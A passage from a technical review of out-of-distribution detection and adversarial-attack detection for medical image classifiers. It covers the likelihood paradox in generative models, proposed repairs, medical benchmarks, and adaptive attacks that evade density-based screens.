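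PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder also assigned some unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on. So did a Glow model trained on small pictures of clothing, which gave handwritten digits 1.833 bits per dimension and new clothing pictures 2.958, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. The effect runs in only one direction, as a Glow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood. The most probable inputs that Nalisnick and colleagues found for their CIFAR-10 model were single-colour squares, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

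Serrà and colleagues used 12 image datasets to find what high-likelihood images have in common. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, single-colour images had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters and digits on black backgrounds. Traffic signs came near the bottom and random noise came last. When they averaged the noise images over larger and larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. They measured simplicity by how small each image became under lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 with each of the three compressors they used. Compressed size alone would therefore detect out-of-distribution images about as well as the density model does, and the model's AUC on images of house numbers was only 8.3%.

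None of these datasets contains scans, but if the pattern carries over to radiology, a screen based on image likelihood would be weakest on mostly blank films, such as those from a failed exposure.

### Why simple images score so well

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the determinant term of the flow, which was clearly larger for house numbers. They retrained Glow with a determinant that is the same for every image, and the house numbers still came out ahead. For this restricted model they could approximate the gap. Let $q$ be the foreign population and $p^*$ the normal one, and suppose both have the same average image $\mathbf{x}_0$. Then

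$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\mathbf{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(\mathbf{x})] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(\mathbf{x}_0)\,(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_q - \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{p^*})\big\}$$

where the $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ terms are the covariances of the pixels. The log-density of the restricted model curves downwards, so the population whose pixels vary less gets the higher likelihood. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs and vary less in all three colour channels. The approximation is crude, but it predicts the same winner whatever parameters the model has learned. That fits another of their results: averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged.

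Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed that house numbers, like the blank square in the Gaussian example, might lie outside the typical set, in a region where the density is high but normal images almost never fall. They report that their typicality test succeeds in several of the difficult cases, although its results for the same two collections vary drastically between types of model. The test uses the average NLL of normal images, and detection was markedly better when they took that average over real training images instead of samples from the model. The two averages would agree if the model were accurate, so this difference counts against the explanation.

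In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) found a similar mismatch. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 should map CIFAR-10 photographs to a thin shell of radius $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4, but the average radii for those photographs, house numbers and celebrity faces were all between 42 and 54. Even the normal images therefore fell outside the model's typical set.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to estimation error. They argue that no number of samples from the CIFAR-10 population would ever include a house number. Under this no-overlap assumption, which Le Lan and Dinh dispute, a perfect model would reject every house number. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this kind of error with a one-dimensional example.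 The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its density peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the real data. Data in two tight clusters at −1 and 1 would produce such a fit.

Estimation error alone doesn't explain why the mistakes favour simple images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace this to the way flows like Glow are built. Each coupling layer leaves some of the pixels, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{id}}$, as they are and uses them to transform the others:

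$$\mathbf{y}_{\text{change}} = \big(\mathbf{x}_{\text{change}} + t(\mathbf{x}_{\text{id}})\big) \odot \exp\big(s(\mathbf{x}_{\text{id}})\big)$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the outputs of a neural network, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The layer's log-determinant is the sum of the values of $s$, so training favours large values. But a large $s$ also pushes the result away from the middle of the Gaussian, unless $t$ has cancelled most of $\mathbf{x}_{\text{change}}$. The likelihood is therefore high when the layer can predict the changing pixels from the others. In the usual checkerboard arrangement, every changing pixel has unchanged neighbours, which mostly have about the same colour. This applies to images of house numbers as well as images of horses. Large patches of one colour are the easiest to predict.

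Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by adding a narrow bottleneck to the network inside each layer, so that it could no longer just copy neighbouring values. The bottleneck reversed the usual failure in a flow trained on clothing, which now gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. It also helped a flow trained on faces, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces. They also showed that flows can tell two collections apart when training explicitly raises the likelihood of one and lowers that of the other, which ordinary training does not do. They proved that for any density fitted to a finite training set, another exists that gives every training image the same likelihood and is arbitrarily high on a chosen set of foreign images.

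In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can assign high density to images it never generates. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones, so they have a lower intrinsic dimension. A model can assign high density to such a thin set while giving it almost no total probability. In their three-dimensional example, the normal data form a flat disc and the foreign data a thin thread. Suppose the disc has a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, while the thread has a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. If the model gives the thread only a thousandth of the total probability, the density in the middle of the thread is still ten times that in the middle of the disc. If the foreign data were more complex than the normal data, high density would mean high probability,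 and the model would generate such images. This explains why a model trained on house numbers correctly assigns lower density to CIFAR-10 images.

Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the explanation, partly because foreign images can score higher than the model's own samples, which it fits perfectly by definition. They seem to disagree with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath less than this suggests, since both groups think the model's density on foreign images is wrong. An error that involves very little probability barely affects the training loss, so a model can make it and still produce good samples and score well on average on new data. Flows' reliance on neighbouring pixels then explains where they make the error. Typicality seems the weakest explanation, but a two-sided test may catch these images even if the theory behind it is wrong.

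### The main repairs

If simplicity inflates the likelihood, one repair is to subtract it. Serrà and colleagues define

$$S(\mathbf{x}) = -\log_2 p(\mathbf{x}) - L(\mathbf{x})$$

where $L(\mathbf{x})$ is the compressed size of the image and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high $S$ is suspicious. Suppose normal films have an NLL of 3.0 and compress to 3.5, so that $S$ is −0.5. A blank film with an NLL of 0.6 looks ideal to the original screen, but if it compresses to 0.1 its $S$ is 0.5, well above the normal films. With this correction the AUC of Glow on house numbers went from 8.3% to 95.0%.

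Detection improved less when the differences were subtler. On CIFAR-100, which holds photographs of the same style as CIFAR-10 but of different objects, the AUC rose from 58.2% to 73.6%. That overstates the gain, because the score partly detected whether an image had been in the training set. New CIFAR-10 photographs should have had an AUC of 50% under the same score, but had 61.8%. With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the AUC on CIFAR-100 was 53.5%, hardly better than guessing.

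*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) uses the log density ratio $\log p(\mathbf{x}) - \log p_{\text{bg}}(\mathbf{x})$, where the background model $p_{\text{bg}}$ is trained on randomly altered copies of the normal data. Features such as an empty background should contribute about equally to both terms, so the subtraction removes their effect, and a low ratio suggests that the input is out of distribution. The method was first applied to a broadly medical problem, recognising DNA from bacteria that were missing from the training data. Serrà's score is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a general-purpose background model.

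Choi and colleagues instead measure how much several models disagree. They train five copies from different random starting points and compute the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(\mathbf{x})] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(\mathbf{x})]$$

If the five log-likelihoods of an image are −98, −99, −100, −101 and −102, the mean is −100, the variance is 2 and the WAIC is −102. Another image might score −80, −85, −90, −95 and −100. Its mean is higher, at −90, but its variance is 50 and its WAIC is −140, so the screen rejects it first. The rejection is due to the variance, which fits the finding that averaging alone achieves nothing.

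Choi and colleagues were surprised that WAIC works. On simulated Gaussian data it is highest at the centre, just like the likelihood, so it should not detect images whose likelihood is too high. Yet it rejected images of house numbers, and did so better than a test of distance from the typical shell. Disagreement between models suggests estimation error, so estimation error explains the result more easily than typicality does. WAIC also depends on the units of the log-likelihood. Converting to values per dimension by dividing every log-likelihood by 3,072 divides the mean by 3,072 but the variance by about 9.4 million, which almost removes the variance correction.

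In 2023, Graham and colleagues proposed a different approach that uses diffusion models. It adds noise to an image, has the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The distance is based partly on a separately trained network's measure of how similar two images look. Kamkari and colleagues' own fix accepts an image only if its likelihood and its estimated intrinsic dimension both exceed their thresholds. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the independent directions in which moving from the image's point in $\mathbf{z}$ noticeably changes the image.

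Their comparison includes pairs on which plain likelihood already works, which researchers often leave out because they seem easy. The AUCs, in per cent, were:

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs faces | Clothing vs digits | House numbers vs CIFAR-10 | House numbers vs faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 6.3 | 39.1 | 7.3 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Flow, likelihood ratio | 29.9 | 39.6 | 66.6 | 30.2 | 9.9 |
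| Flow, complexity correction | 83.5 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 77.1 | 63.9 |
| Flow, two thresholds | 93.6 | 65.5 | 95.1 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Diffusion likelihood | 6.4 | 36.0 | 24.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Diffusion reconstruction | 87.6 | 63.0 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Diffusion, two thresholds | 94.4 | 64.8 | 91.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

The first collection in each column heading is the normal one. Likelihood ratios and the complexity correction both worsened results that had been nearly perfect. When the normal images are simple, a foreign image has a high NLL largely because it is complex, and subtracting complexity removes that evidence. A hospital that can't predict which kind of foreign image will arrive needs a score that performs well in every column. By that standard, reconstruction and the two-threshold method look best, though neither separates faces from CIFAR-10 images well.

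The two-threshold figures need some caution because the AUC is based on the best pair of thresholds for each foreign collection. Fixing the false alarm rate determines the threshold when there is only one, but many pairs of thresholds can give the same rate. The method can never do worse than likelihood alone in this table, because switching off the second threshold is always an option. A working screen needs one pair set before it receives the foreign images.

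Kirichenko and colleagues had more success when they fitted flows to image features instead of raw pixels. They took 1,792 features per image from a classifier trained on everyday photographs. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers then detected images from the other two collections with AUCs close to 100%. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features detected house numbers with an AUC of 73%, which is much better than with raw pixels but still far from reliable. There were more than half as many features as pixel values, so the lower dimension is unlikely to explain the improvement.

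### Results on medical images

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that photographs of the retina may be fairly easy to separate from other images, because standard procedures and dedicated cameras make the retinal photographs look much alike. How well this generalises depends on the kind of out-of-distribution image.

Cao and colleagues compared 16 detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and microscope images of tissue. They sorted the foreign images into badly prepared scans, scans with unseen conditions or artefacts, and unrelated pictures such as cats. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) object that pictures of cats have little relevance in a clinic and that most of the tests use only one foreign collection. They also review the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, a competition on MRI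 scans of healthy adults and CT scans of patients referred for colonoscopy. Its foreign images included artificial corruptions and unseen conditions. Gutbrod and colleagues judge none of the entries robust enough for clinical use because performance varied so much between types of anomaly.

OpenMIBOOD covers three tasks. One classifier sorts small crops of stained tumour tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else. Another recognises instruments in video frames from gallbladder operations, and the third separates brain MRI scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors that work without retraining the classifier. All of them use its features or outputs, so the benchmark does not test detectors based on image likelihood. The table gives AUCs in per cent for three of the detectors. The first uses the Mahalanobis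 distance in the last layer before the output, the second combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers, and the third uses the classifier's confidence.

| Normal images | Foreign images | Last layer | Many layers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue | Same tumour type, other scanners | 58.6 | 99.2 | 53.4 |
| | Other tumour types, some from dogs | 63.2 | 91.8 | 55.9 |
| | Cervical and breast cell samples | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
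| Gallbladder surgery | Same operation with smoke | 56.0 | 65.1 | 32.0 |
| | Other instruments or operations | 76.5 | 97.1 | 50.2 |
| | Bowel polyps and eye surgery | 51.5 | 98.5 | 32.5 |
| Brain MRI | Other scanner or MRI setting | 96.3 | 100.0 | 37.0 |
| | Strokes, tumours and CT scans | 96.2 | 99.5 | 53.5 |
| | Heart and abdomen | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 |

Images of the wrong body part or tissue are often easy to detect. Every heart or abdominal scan sent to the brain model stood out, and cervical cells mostly stood out from tumour tissue. But the last-layer distance was barely better than guessing at detecting images of bowel polyps and eye operations. The classifier had learned to recognise surgical instruments, and it labelled polyp images "no instrument" with higher scores than it gave to normal frames. Its features record only which instrument is present, so they change little when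 the image shows the wrong part of the body.

Instruments the classifier had never seen produced a similar result. Frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs mostly landed near the class for graspers, a common type of forceps. When the classifier labelled such a frame a grasper, its average confidence was 94%, compared with 79% for normal frames with that label. An out-of-distribution image can therefore be close to the mean of a normal class even if nobody has optimised it.

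The figures for many layers look far better, but Gutbrod and colleagues mark them as potentially misleading. Early layers respond to colours and edges, which change with the scanner or stain, and most of the foreign collections differ from the normal images in these ways as well as in content. The method did much worse on a set of tumour images that came from the same scanner and institution as the normal ones and differed only in cell type. It separated another set almost perfectly, but that set also differed in species, scanner and institution. Anthony and Kamnitsas had already found that the best layer depends on the anomaly, and combining layers avoids having to choose one. But the method learns each layer's weight from examples of foreign images, here validation images from the same collections as the near tests, so it loses the advantage of needing only normal scans.

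How well a screen detects unseen disease is harder to judge than the brain results suggest. The scans with strokes and tumours came from different collections than the normal ones, so they may also differ in scanner and processing. Gutbrod and colleagues limited this problem by matching the type of MRI and excluding poor scans. Still, the last-layer distance detects a change of scanner or MRI setting about as well as it detects the group with strokes and tumours, and it may have detected the origin of those scans as well as the disease. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses a cleaner design, splitting a single medical collection by diagnosis. It trains on some classes, such as healthy scans, and holds out the rest as foreign. It uses other collections only for a separate test of gross errors.

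Results on everyday photographs are a poor guide to which detector a hospital should choose. Gutbrod and colleagues found that feature-based methods tended to do better on their medical tasks, while methods based on the classifier's outputs did better on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They suggest this is because medical images vary less, so each class forms a tighter cluster. In their data, pixel brightness had an average standard deviation of about 0.15 in the tissue and surgery images and 0.23 in ImageNet. The explanation is plausible, but they leave the question open.

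### Why good results on test collections say little about attackers

An AUC measures how well a screen separates normal images from one particular collection of foreign images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that, under mild conditions, every score that turns an image into a single number does no better than random guessing against some foreign population. One can build such a population for a likelihood screen by replacing all normal images of equal likelihood with copies of one of them. The new population is quite different from the normal one, but its likelihoods have the same distribution, so the AUC is exactly 50%. A near-perfect AUC on unaltered heart scans therefore shows that the screen detects those scans, but it is little evidence that the screen would detect heart scans altered to evade it.

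An attacker can also choose which image to submit. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the many-layer distance accepted an average of 12% of the foreign images in the middle group of each task, and the last-layer distance accepted 51%. A 12% rate might be acceptable for accidental mix-ups. But if someone can keep submitting unmodified images, and each has an independent 12% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 92%. With the last-layer distance, four attempts give a chance of about 94%.

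## Experiments with attacks that ignore the screen

Much of the early confidence in density screens came from tests against oblivious attacks, which target only the classifier. Several screens detected these attacks almost perfectly on medical images.

An altered image that fools one classifier often fools others too, which suggests that the image itself is abnormal. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) proposed that attacked images mostly lie where the training distribution has very low probability. If so, classifiers trained on the same data would all lack examples there and would tend to fail on the same images. A density model could then detect the attack without information about the classifier or the attacker's method.

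### PixelDefend's test

To check this, Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 photographs and turned its likelihoods into p-values. If $T$ of the $N$ training images are no more probable than the new image, then

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. Rejecting images with a p-value below 0.05 therefore sets a quantile threshold that wrongly rejects about 5% of clean photographs, provided that they score like the training images. They seemed to, because the p-values of clean test photographs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

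Song and colleagues then attacked a classifier that was right on 92% of clean photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8 grey levels out of 255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step along the gradient, cut its accuracy to 15%. The basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps, and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a very small change that alters the label, both cut it to zero. PixelCNN gave the attacked photographs systematically lower likelihoods. The p-values separated FGSM and BIM images from clean ones especially well, and CW images less well, presumably because CW makes smaller changes.

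Random noise of the same size also lowered the p-values, although the classifier still classified 87% of the noisy photographs correctly. The test therefore responds to noise whether or not the noise changes the classifier's prediction. PixelCNN cannot predict the noise from neighbouring pixels, so the likelihood falls across the whole image. Serrà and colleagues found that flows assign the lowest likelihood to noise and the highest to very simple images, which is probably the same effect. If so, image likelihood falls as images become more complex, which would largely explain why it detects oblivious attacks and accepts photographs of house numbers.

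Song and colleagues note that PixelCNN readily detects changes that lower an image's probability, but not those that raise it. Their defence, PixelDefend, makes changes that raise it. It goes through the pixels in order and gives each the most probable value within 16 grey levels, then passes the cleaned image to the classifier. After this treatment, the p-values of CW images were barely distinguishable from those of normal photographs. Small pixel changes can therefore move an image back across the threshold, although here they usually restored the right label as well. An attacker would need to raise the probability and keep the wrong label. Song and colleagues tried to attack the combined system and failed, but others later succeeded.

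### Near-perfect scores on medical images

PixelDefend's experiments did not use medical images. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed was the first study of whether attacks on medical images can be detected. They trained classifiers to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. BIM, CW and projected gradient descent (PGD) each cut accuracy below 0.5% on all three datasets while changing each pixel by at most one grey level.

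The attacks were also easy to detect. The table gives each detector's lowest and highest AUC (in per cent) over the four attacks.

| Detector | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density of features | 100.0 | 99.3–100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random forest on features | 99.97–100.0 | 99.97–100.0 | 98.7–99.8 |
| Support vector machine on coarsened features | 98.9–99.95 | 87.6–99.2 | 86.5–95.5 |
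| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 94.2–99.6 | 78.4–96.9 | 64.8–95.9 |

Only the kernel density detector is a density screen. It measures how closely training images of the same class surround an image's features in the second-to-last layer. The random forest and the support vector machine are classifiers trained on both clean and attacked images to tell them apart. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how the distances to an image's nearest neighbours grow. It did worst against the single-step FGSM attack on every collection.

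Ma and colleagues trained all four detectors on attacked images, which a designer who doesn't know the attack could not do. This matters little for kernel density, because its detector is a logistic regression on a single number. The regression can only preserve or reverse the ranking of images, so the AUC measures the density alone. On everyday photographs, by contrast, earlier studies had often found AUCs below 80% for such detectors against FGSM or BIM.

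The results are weaker than they look for two reasons. Ma and colleagues report that a detector trained on one type of attack detected the others with an AUC of 100%, but they trained and tested it on the same scans, so it had already seen the clean images. Also, the chest classifier had an AUC of only 61% before any attack, despite an accuracy of 94%. It had probably learned to classify nearly every film as healthy, and an attack on such a classifier may leave different traces from an attack on one that recognises the disease.

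However, better classifiers gave similar results. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and CT volumes of brain haemorrhages. Their retinal and chest classifiers had AUCs of 99.5% and 97.0%. A detector that combined Mahalanobis distances from all layers had an AUC of at least 99.8% against every conventional attack in their main comparison, and kernel density had at least 98.8%. A detector that measured how much the classifier's scores varied when random features were switched off did much worse, with AUCs as low as 49.2%. The retinal test used only about 218 photographs, so a single photograph changes a detection rate by almost half a percentage point.

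### Gaussian screens that learn only from clean scans

Li and Zhu (2020) built a simpler detector for chest X-rays that needs no attacked images. They fitted one multivariate Gaussian to the features in the last hidden layer and rejected X-rays whose features had a low density under this distribution. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) list this detector among the methods that detected attacks on medical images with nearly 100% accuracy.

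Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, combined a density screen with a classifier that is harder to fool. The classifier sorts optical coherence tomography scans, which show cross-sections of the retina, into three diseases and normal. They trained it on attacked scans with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. Because they had few labelled scans, they added unlabelled ones and used the classifier's own predictions as labels. The screen fits a mixture of Gaussians for each class to the last hidden layer's features of 4,000 clean scans.

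A PGD attack with a budget of 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 grey levels, caused an ordinary classifier to misclassify 885 of 1,000 test scans. A classifier trained with the paper's method misclassified 136. The screen detected these 136 attacks with an average area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.973, compared with 0.852 for the screen on the ordinary classifier.

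Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of positive cases, so AUPRC can't be read the same way as AUC. Guessing would score about 0.12 if the 136 attacks are the positives and 0.88 if the 1,000 clean scans are, so 0.973 is excellent in the first case but much less remarkable in the second. Li, Pan and Zhu don't state which they chose. The comparison with 0.852 is also uneven, because the number of attacks differs so much between the two classifiers.

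Li, Pan and Zhu also counted mistakes at a fixed threshold, adding wrong diagnoses of clean scans, rejected clean scans and undetected attacks that caused a wrong diagnosis. With their trained classifier, the screen lowered this total only from 0.223 to 0.215 per test scan. Detecting all 136 attacks with no false alarms would have lowered it by 0.136. So either the screen missed most of the attacks at that threshold, or rejected clean scans offset the detections. When they doubled the budget, the classifier's accuracy on attacked scans dropped from 86.4% to 17.5%, and the screen reduced the total much more, from 0.912 to 0.450.

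### Why attacked scans stand out

Ma and colleagues attribute the ease of detecting these attacks to where they act. They mapped which parts of each image most influenced the classifier. In a photograph of a cat, an attack shifted the most influential region from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, the region shifted from the lesion to areas unrelated to the disease. They also found that the internal activations for a medical image tend to cover only a small region, so a distortion elsewhere stands out. These observations come from example images and are consistent with several mechanisms.

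Yao and colleagues instead start from the attacker's gradient. Take a classifier with two diagnoses, 0 and 1, and an attacker who wants diagnosis 1. Let $z_i$ be a feature in the penultimate layer, $w_{ik}$ its weight in the score $l_k$ for diagnosis $k$, and $p_k$ the resulting probability. The attacker minimises the loss $J = -\ln p_1$. With two diagnoses, the loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

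$$\begin{aligned}
J &= \ln\big(1 + e^{\,l_0 - l_1}\big) \\
\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} &= \frac{e^{\,l_0 - l_1}}{1 + e^{\,l_0 - l_1}} \cdot \frac{\partial (l_0 - l_1)}{\partial z_i} \\
&= p_0\,(w_{i0} - w_{i1})
\end{aligned}$$

The fraction in the second line is $p_0$, the probability of diagnosis 0. The weights stay fixed during the attack and $p_0$ is always positive, so the derivative never changes sign. If a feature's weight for diagnosis 1 exceeds its weight for diagnosis 0 by 0.5, the derivative is −0.45 when $p_1$ is 0.1 and −0.05 when $p_1$ is 0.9. Raising this feature always reduces the loss, even if the feature is already far above its normal range. The gradient gets smaller as $p_1$ rises, but BIM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so they continue with full-sized steps.

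The theorem concerns features, but an attacker can only change pixels, and the network in between might alter the direction of the change. Yao and colleagues therefore measured how the features moved during attacks. The movements were similar from one step to the next and between attack methods, and features with larger weight differences tended to change more.

A constant direction doesn't prove that the features end up somewhere abnormal, because scans that really show diagnosis 1 lie in roughly the same direction. The attack may overshoot those scans, but this is unlikely to fully explain why the detector catches it. The version of CW in these experiments stops once diagnosis 1 leads by a margin typical of the dataset, and the Mahalanobis detector still had an AUC of 99.8% or more against it. The attack reproduces only the score, whereas a real disease probably changes many features together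 in a characteristic pattern.

The guarantee is weaker when there are more than two diagnoses, because Yao and colleagues prove it only for features whose largest weight belongs to the diagnosis the attacker wants. If the weights were random, about a tenth of the features in a ten-class classifier would meet this condition. This could help explain why attacks on ten-class photograph classifiers were harder to detect, but the Mahalanobis detector still had an AUC of 100% on the four-class brain CT classifier.

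The theorem applies equally to photographs and scans, so it cannot explain the difference between them. To investigate this difference, Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that used BIM to push a layer's average activation as far up or down as possible while changing each pixel by at most one grey level. The table converts the results in their 2020 paper for retinal images and CIFAR-10 photographs to percentage changes.

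| Layer | Retina, pushed up | CIFAR-10, pushed up | Retina, pushed down | CIFAR-10, pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | +77% | +18% | −32% | −15% |
| 45 | +283% | +22% | −56% | −18% |
| 48 | +446% | +39% | −74% | −22% |

The gap widens with depth, which matters because many feature-density screens use a late layer. The features of medical images still changed more when the 2023 paper added chest X-rays and ImageNet, whose photographs are far larger than CIFAR-10's. This result largely answers the objection that the retinal images, at 256 pixels wide, gave the attacker 64 times as many pixels to change as the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide.

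The explanations of Ma and Yao may describe the same thing. Late features are usually averages over the whole image. Suppose a feature responds to small bleeds in the retina, and its map has 64 positions. A real bleed that activates 4 positions with strength 1 gives an average of about 0.06. An attack that produces a response of only 0.5 at 40 positions gives 0.31, five times as much. The diffuse activity outside the lesion would then push the feature outwards. Neither group tested this directly.

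### Larger changes and changes confined to lesions

If attacks push features steadily outwards, larger changes should be easier to detect. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, found this pattern in cancer imaging with chest CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Their five detectors were all classifiers trained on clean and attacked images, so the results are only indirect evidence about density screens. When they doubled the perturbation limit of a BIM attack from 0.004 to 0.008, the random forest's accuracy at telling clean from attacked images rose from 61.7% to 75.9% on mammograms and from 70.9% to 97.9% on MRI. Guessing would score 50%. A neural network detector scored 100% on mammograms at both limits.

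A damaging attack can still be hard to detect, depending on the detector. In Joel and colleagues' experiments at the smaller budget, PGD cut the mammogram classifier's accuracy from 76.4% to 23.9%, almost exactly what reversing every answer would give, yet the random forest detector was right only 67.1% of the time. This limits the reassurance they take from their view that the small changes that escape detection also do less damage.

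Ma and colleagues suggested that attackers might avoid detection by altering the diseased region. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) built an attack that changes only the lesion. One neural network outlines the lesion, and another generates a perturbation inside the outline. Training rewards perturbations that cause wrong diagnoses and change which regions influence the classifier, while preserving the image's fine texture. On skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, the attack succeeded 43% to 86% of the time against classifiers not used to build it.

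Even with the changes confined to the lesion, the influence moved away from it to areas less relevant to the diagnosis. An attack can therefore produce the shift that Ma and colleagues observed without altering pixels outside the lesion. This counts against the simplest version of their explanation, that the shift occurs because the perturbation covers the whole image. It does not show that LatAtk evades detection, because Li, Huang and colleagues tested no detector, and the attack's objective encourages the shift, which might make the features more conspicuous. They also state the budget as both 0.01 and 0.1, and the larger figure would be about 25 times what Ma and colleagues needed. A useful test would confine an ordinary attack to the lesion, keep the budget at one grey level, and compare the feature density with that of an unrestricted attack.

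### What an oblivious test can support

Results against oblivious attacks can rule a screen out. An informed attacker can always use the oblivious attack, so a screen can't do better against the best informed attacker than against an uninformed one. The detector based on switching off features had an AUC of about 50% against some ordinary attacks, which is enough to reject it without designing a special attack. For the same reason, a figure such as 99.8% is only an upper limit on a screen's performance against an informed attacker.

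The figure is a fair estimate for an attacker who uses a standard attack program and assumes that only the classifier will examine the scan. In most of these experiments, the attacker also knows every weight of the classifier, which is odd for someone unaware of the screen. This might happen if a hospital adds a private screen to a published model, but the attacker may learn that the screen exists the first time the system rejects a scan.

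Yao and colleagues' theorem also indicates why a high score may not last. It holds because the attacker follows the classification loss alone. Suppose the attacker adds the screen's score with weight $\lambda$, and that the screen uses a squared Mahalanobis distance with uncorrelated features. The derivative becomes

$$p_0\,(w_{i0} - w_{i1}) + 2\lambda\,\frac{z_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the normal mean and standard deviation of the feature. In the earlier example the first term was −0.45. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\sigma_i = 1$, the second term cancels it once the feature is 2.25 above its mean, and beyond that point the attack pushes the feature back. The features of medical images, which Yao and colleagues found so easy to move outwards, may be just as easy to hold in place. Attackers who took the screen into account later defeated both Li and Zhu's single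 Gaussian and the mixture version.

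## Attacks on the image likelihood of generative models

PixelCNN's likelihood detected nearly all oblivious attacks on photographs, which ignore the detector, but it detected none once researchers optimised the images for both a high likelihood and the wrong label. Similar methods can give out-of-distribution images the same likelihoods as normal ones, or give a normal image a very low likelihood. The experiments below used digits, clothing or photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about medical scans.

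### Misclassified images that look more probable

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) first repeated PixelDefend's oblivious test. Their PixelCNN gave new CIFAR-10 photographs an average negative log-likelihood of 3.02 bits per dimension. They attacked a classifier with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 8 grey levels out of 255. A threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension rejected 1% of clean photographs and 99.7% of attacked ones.

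They then added the screen's score to the attacker's objective:

$$\min_{\mathbf{x}'} \; \Big[\, l_y(\mathbf{x}') - \max_{j \neq y} l_j(\mathbf{x}') \,\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathbf{x}') \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\|_\infty \le 8$$

Here $l_j$ is the classifier's score for class $j$, and $y$ is the right class. The bracket is a margin that becomes negative when a wrong class scores higher than $y$. Each search started from a random point within the budget and took at most 100 steps. At the same threshold, the screen now detected 0% of the adversarial images. The classifier got these images wrong, and PixelCNN gave them a higher likelihood than the originals.

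An attacker doesn't need to go that far, because the threshold is 1.66 bits per dimension above the average, or about 5,100 bits over a photograph's 3,072 values. A typical photograph can therefore become $2^{5{,}100}$ times less probable and still pass. An oblivious attack uses up this allowance because its unpredictable noise makes the image less probable. The adaptive attack probably offsets this drop by smoothing other fine detail.

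The attack also needs a usable gradient. Song and colleagues reported that gradient descent on PixelCNN lowered the likelihood they were trying to raise. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by using a version of PixelCNN that replaces the 256 separate categories for pixel values with a mixture of smooth curves.

The 0% figure applies to a one-sided threshold. To pass a typicality test as well, the attacker could penalise any change from the original photograph's NLL. This is an easier target than a higher likelihood because the original already meets it.

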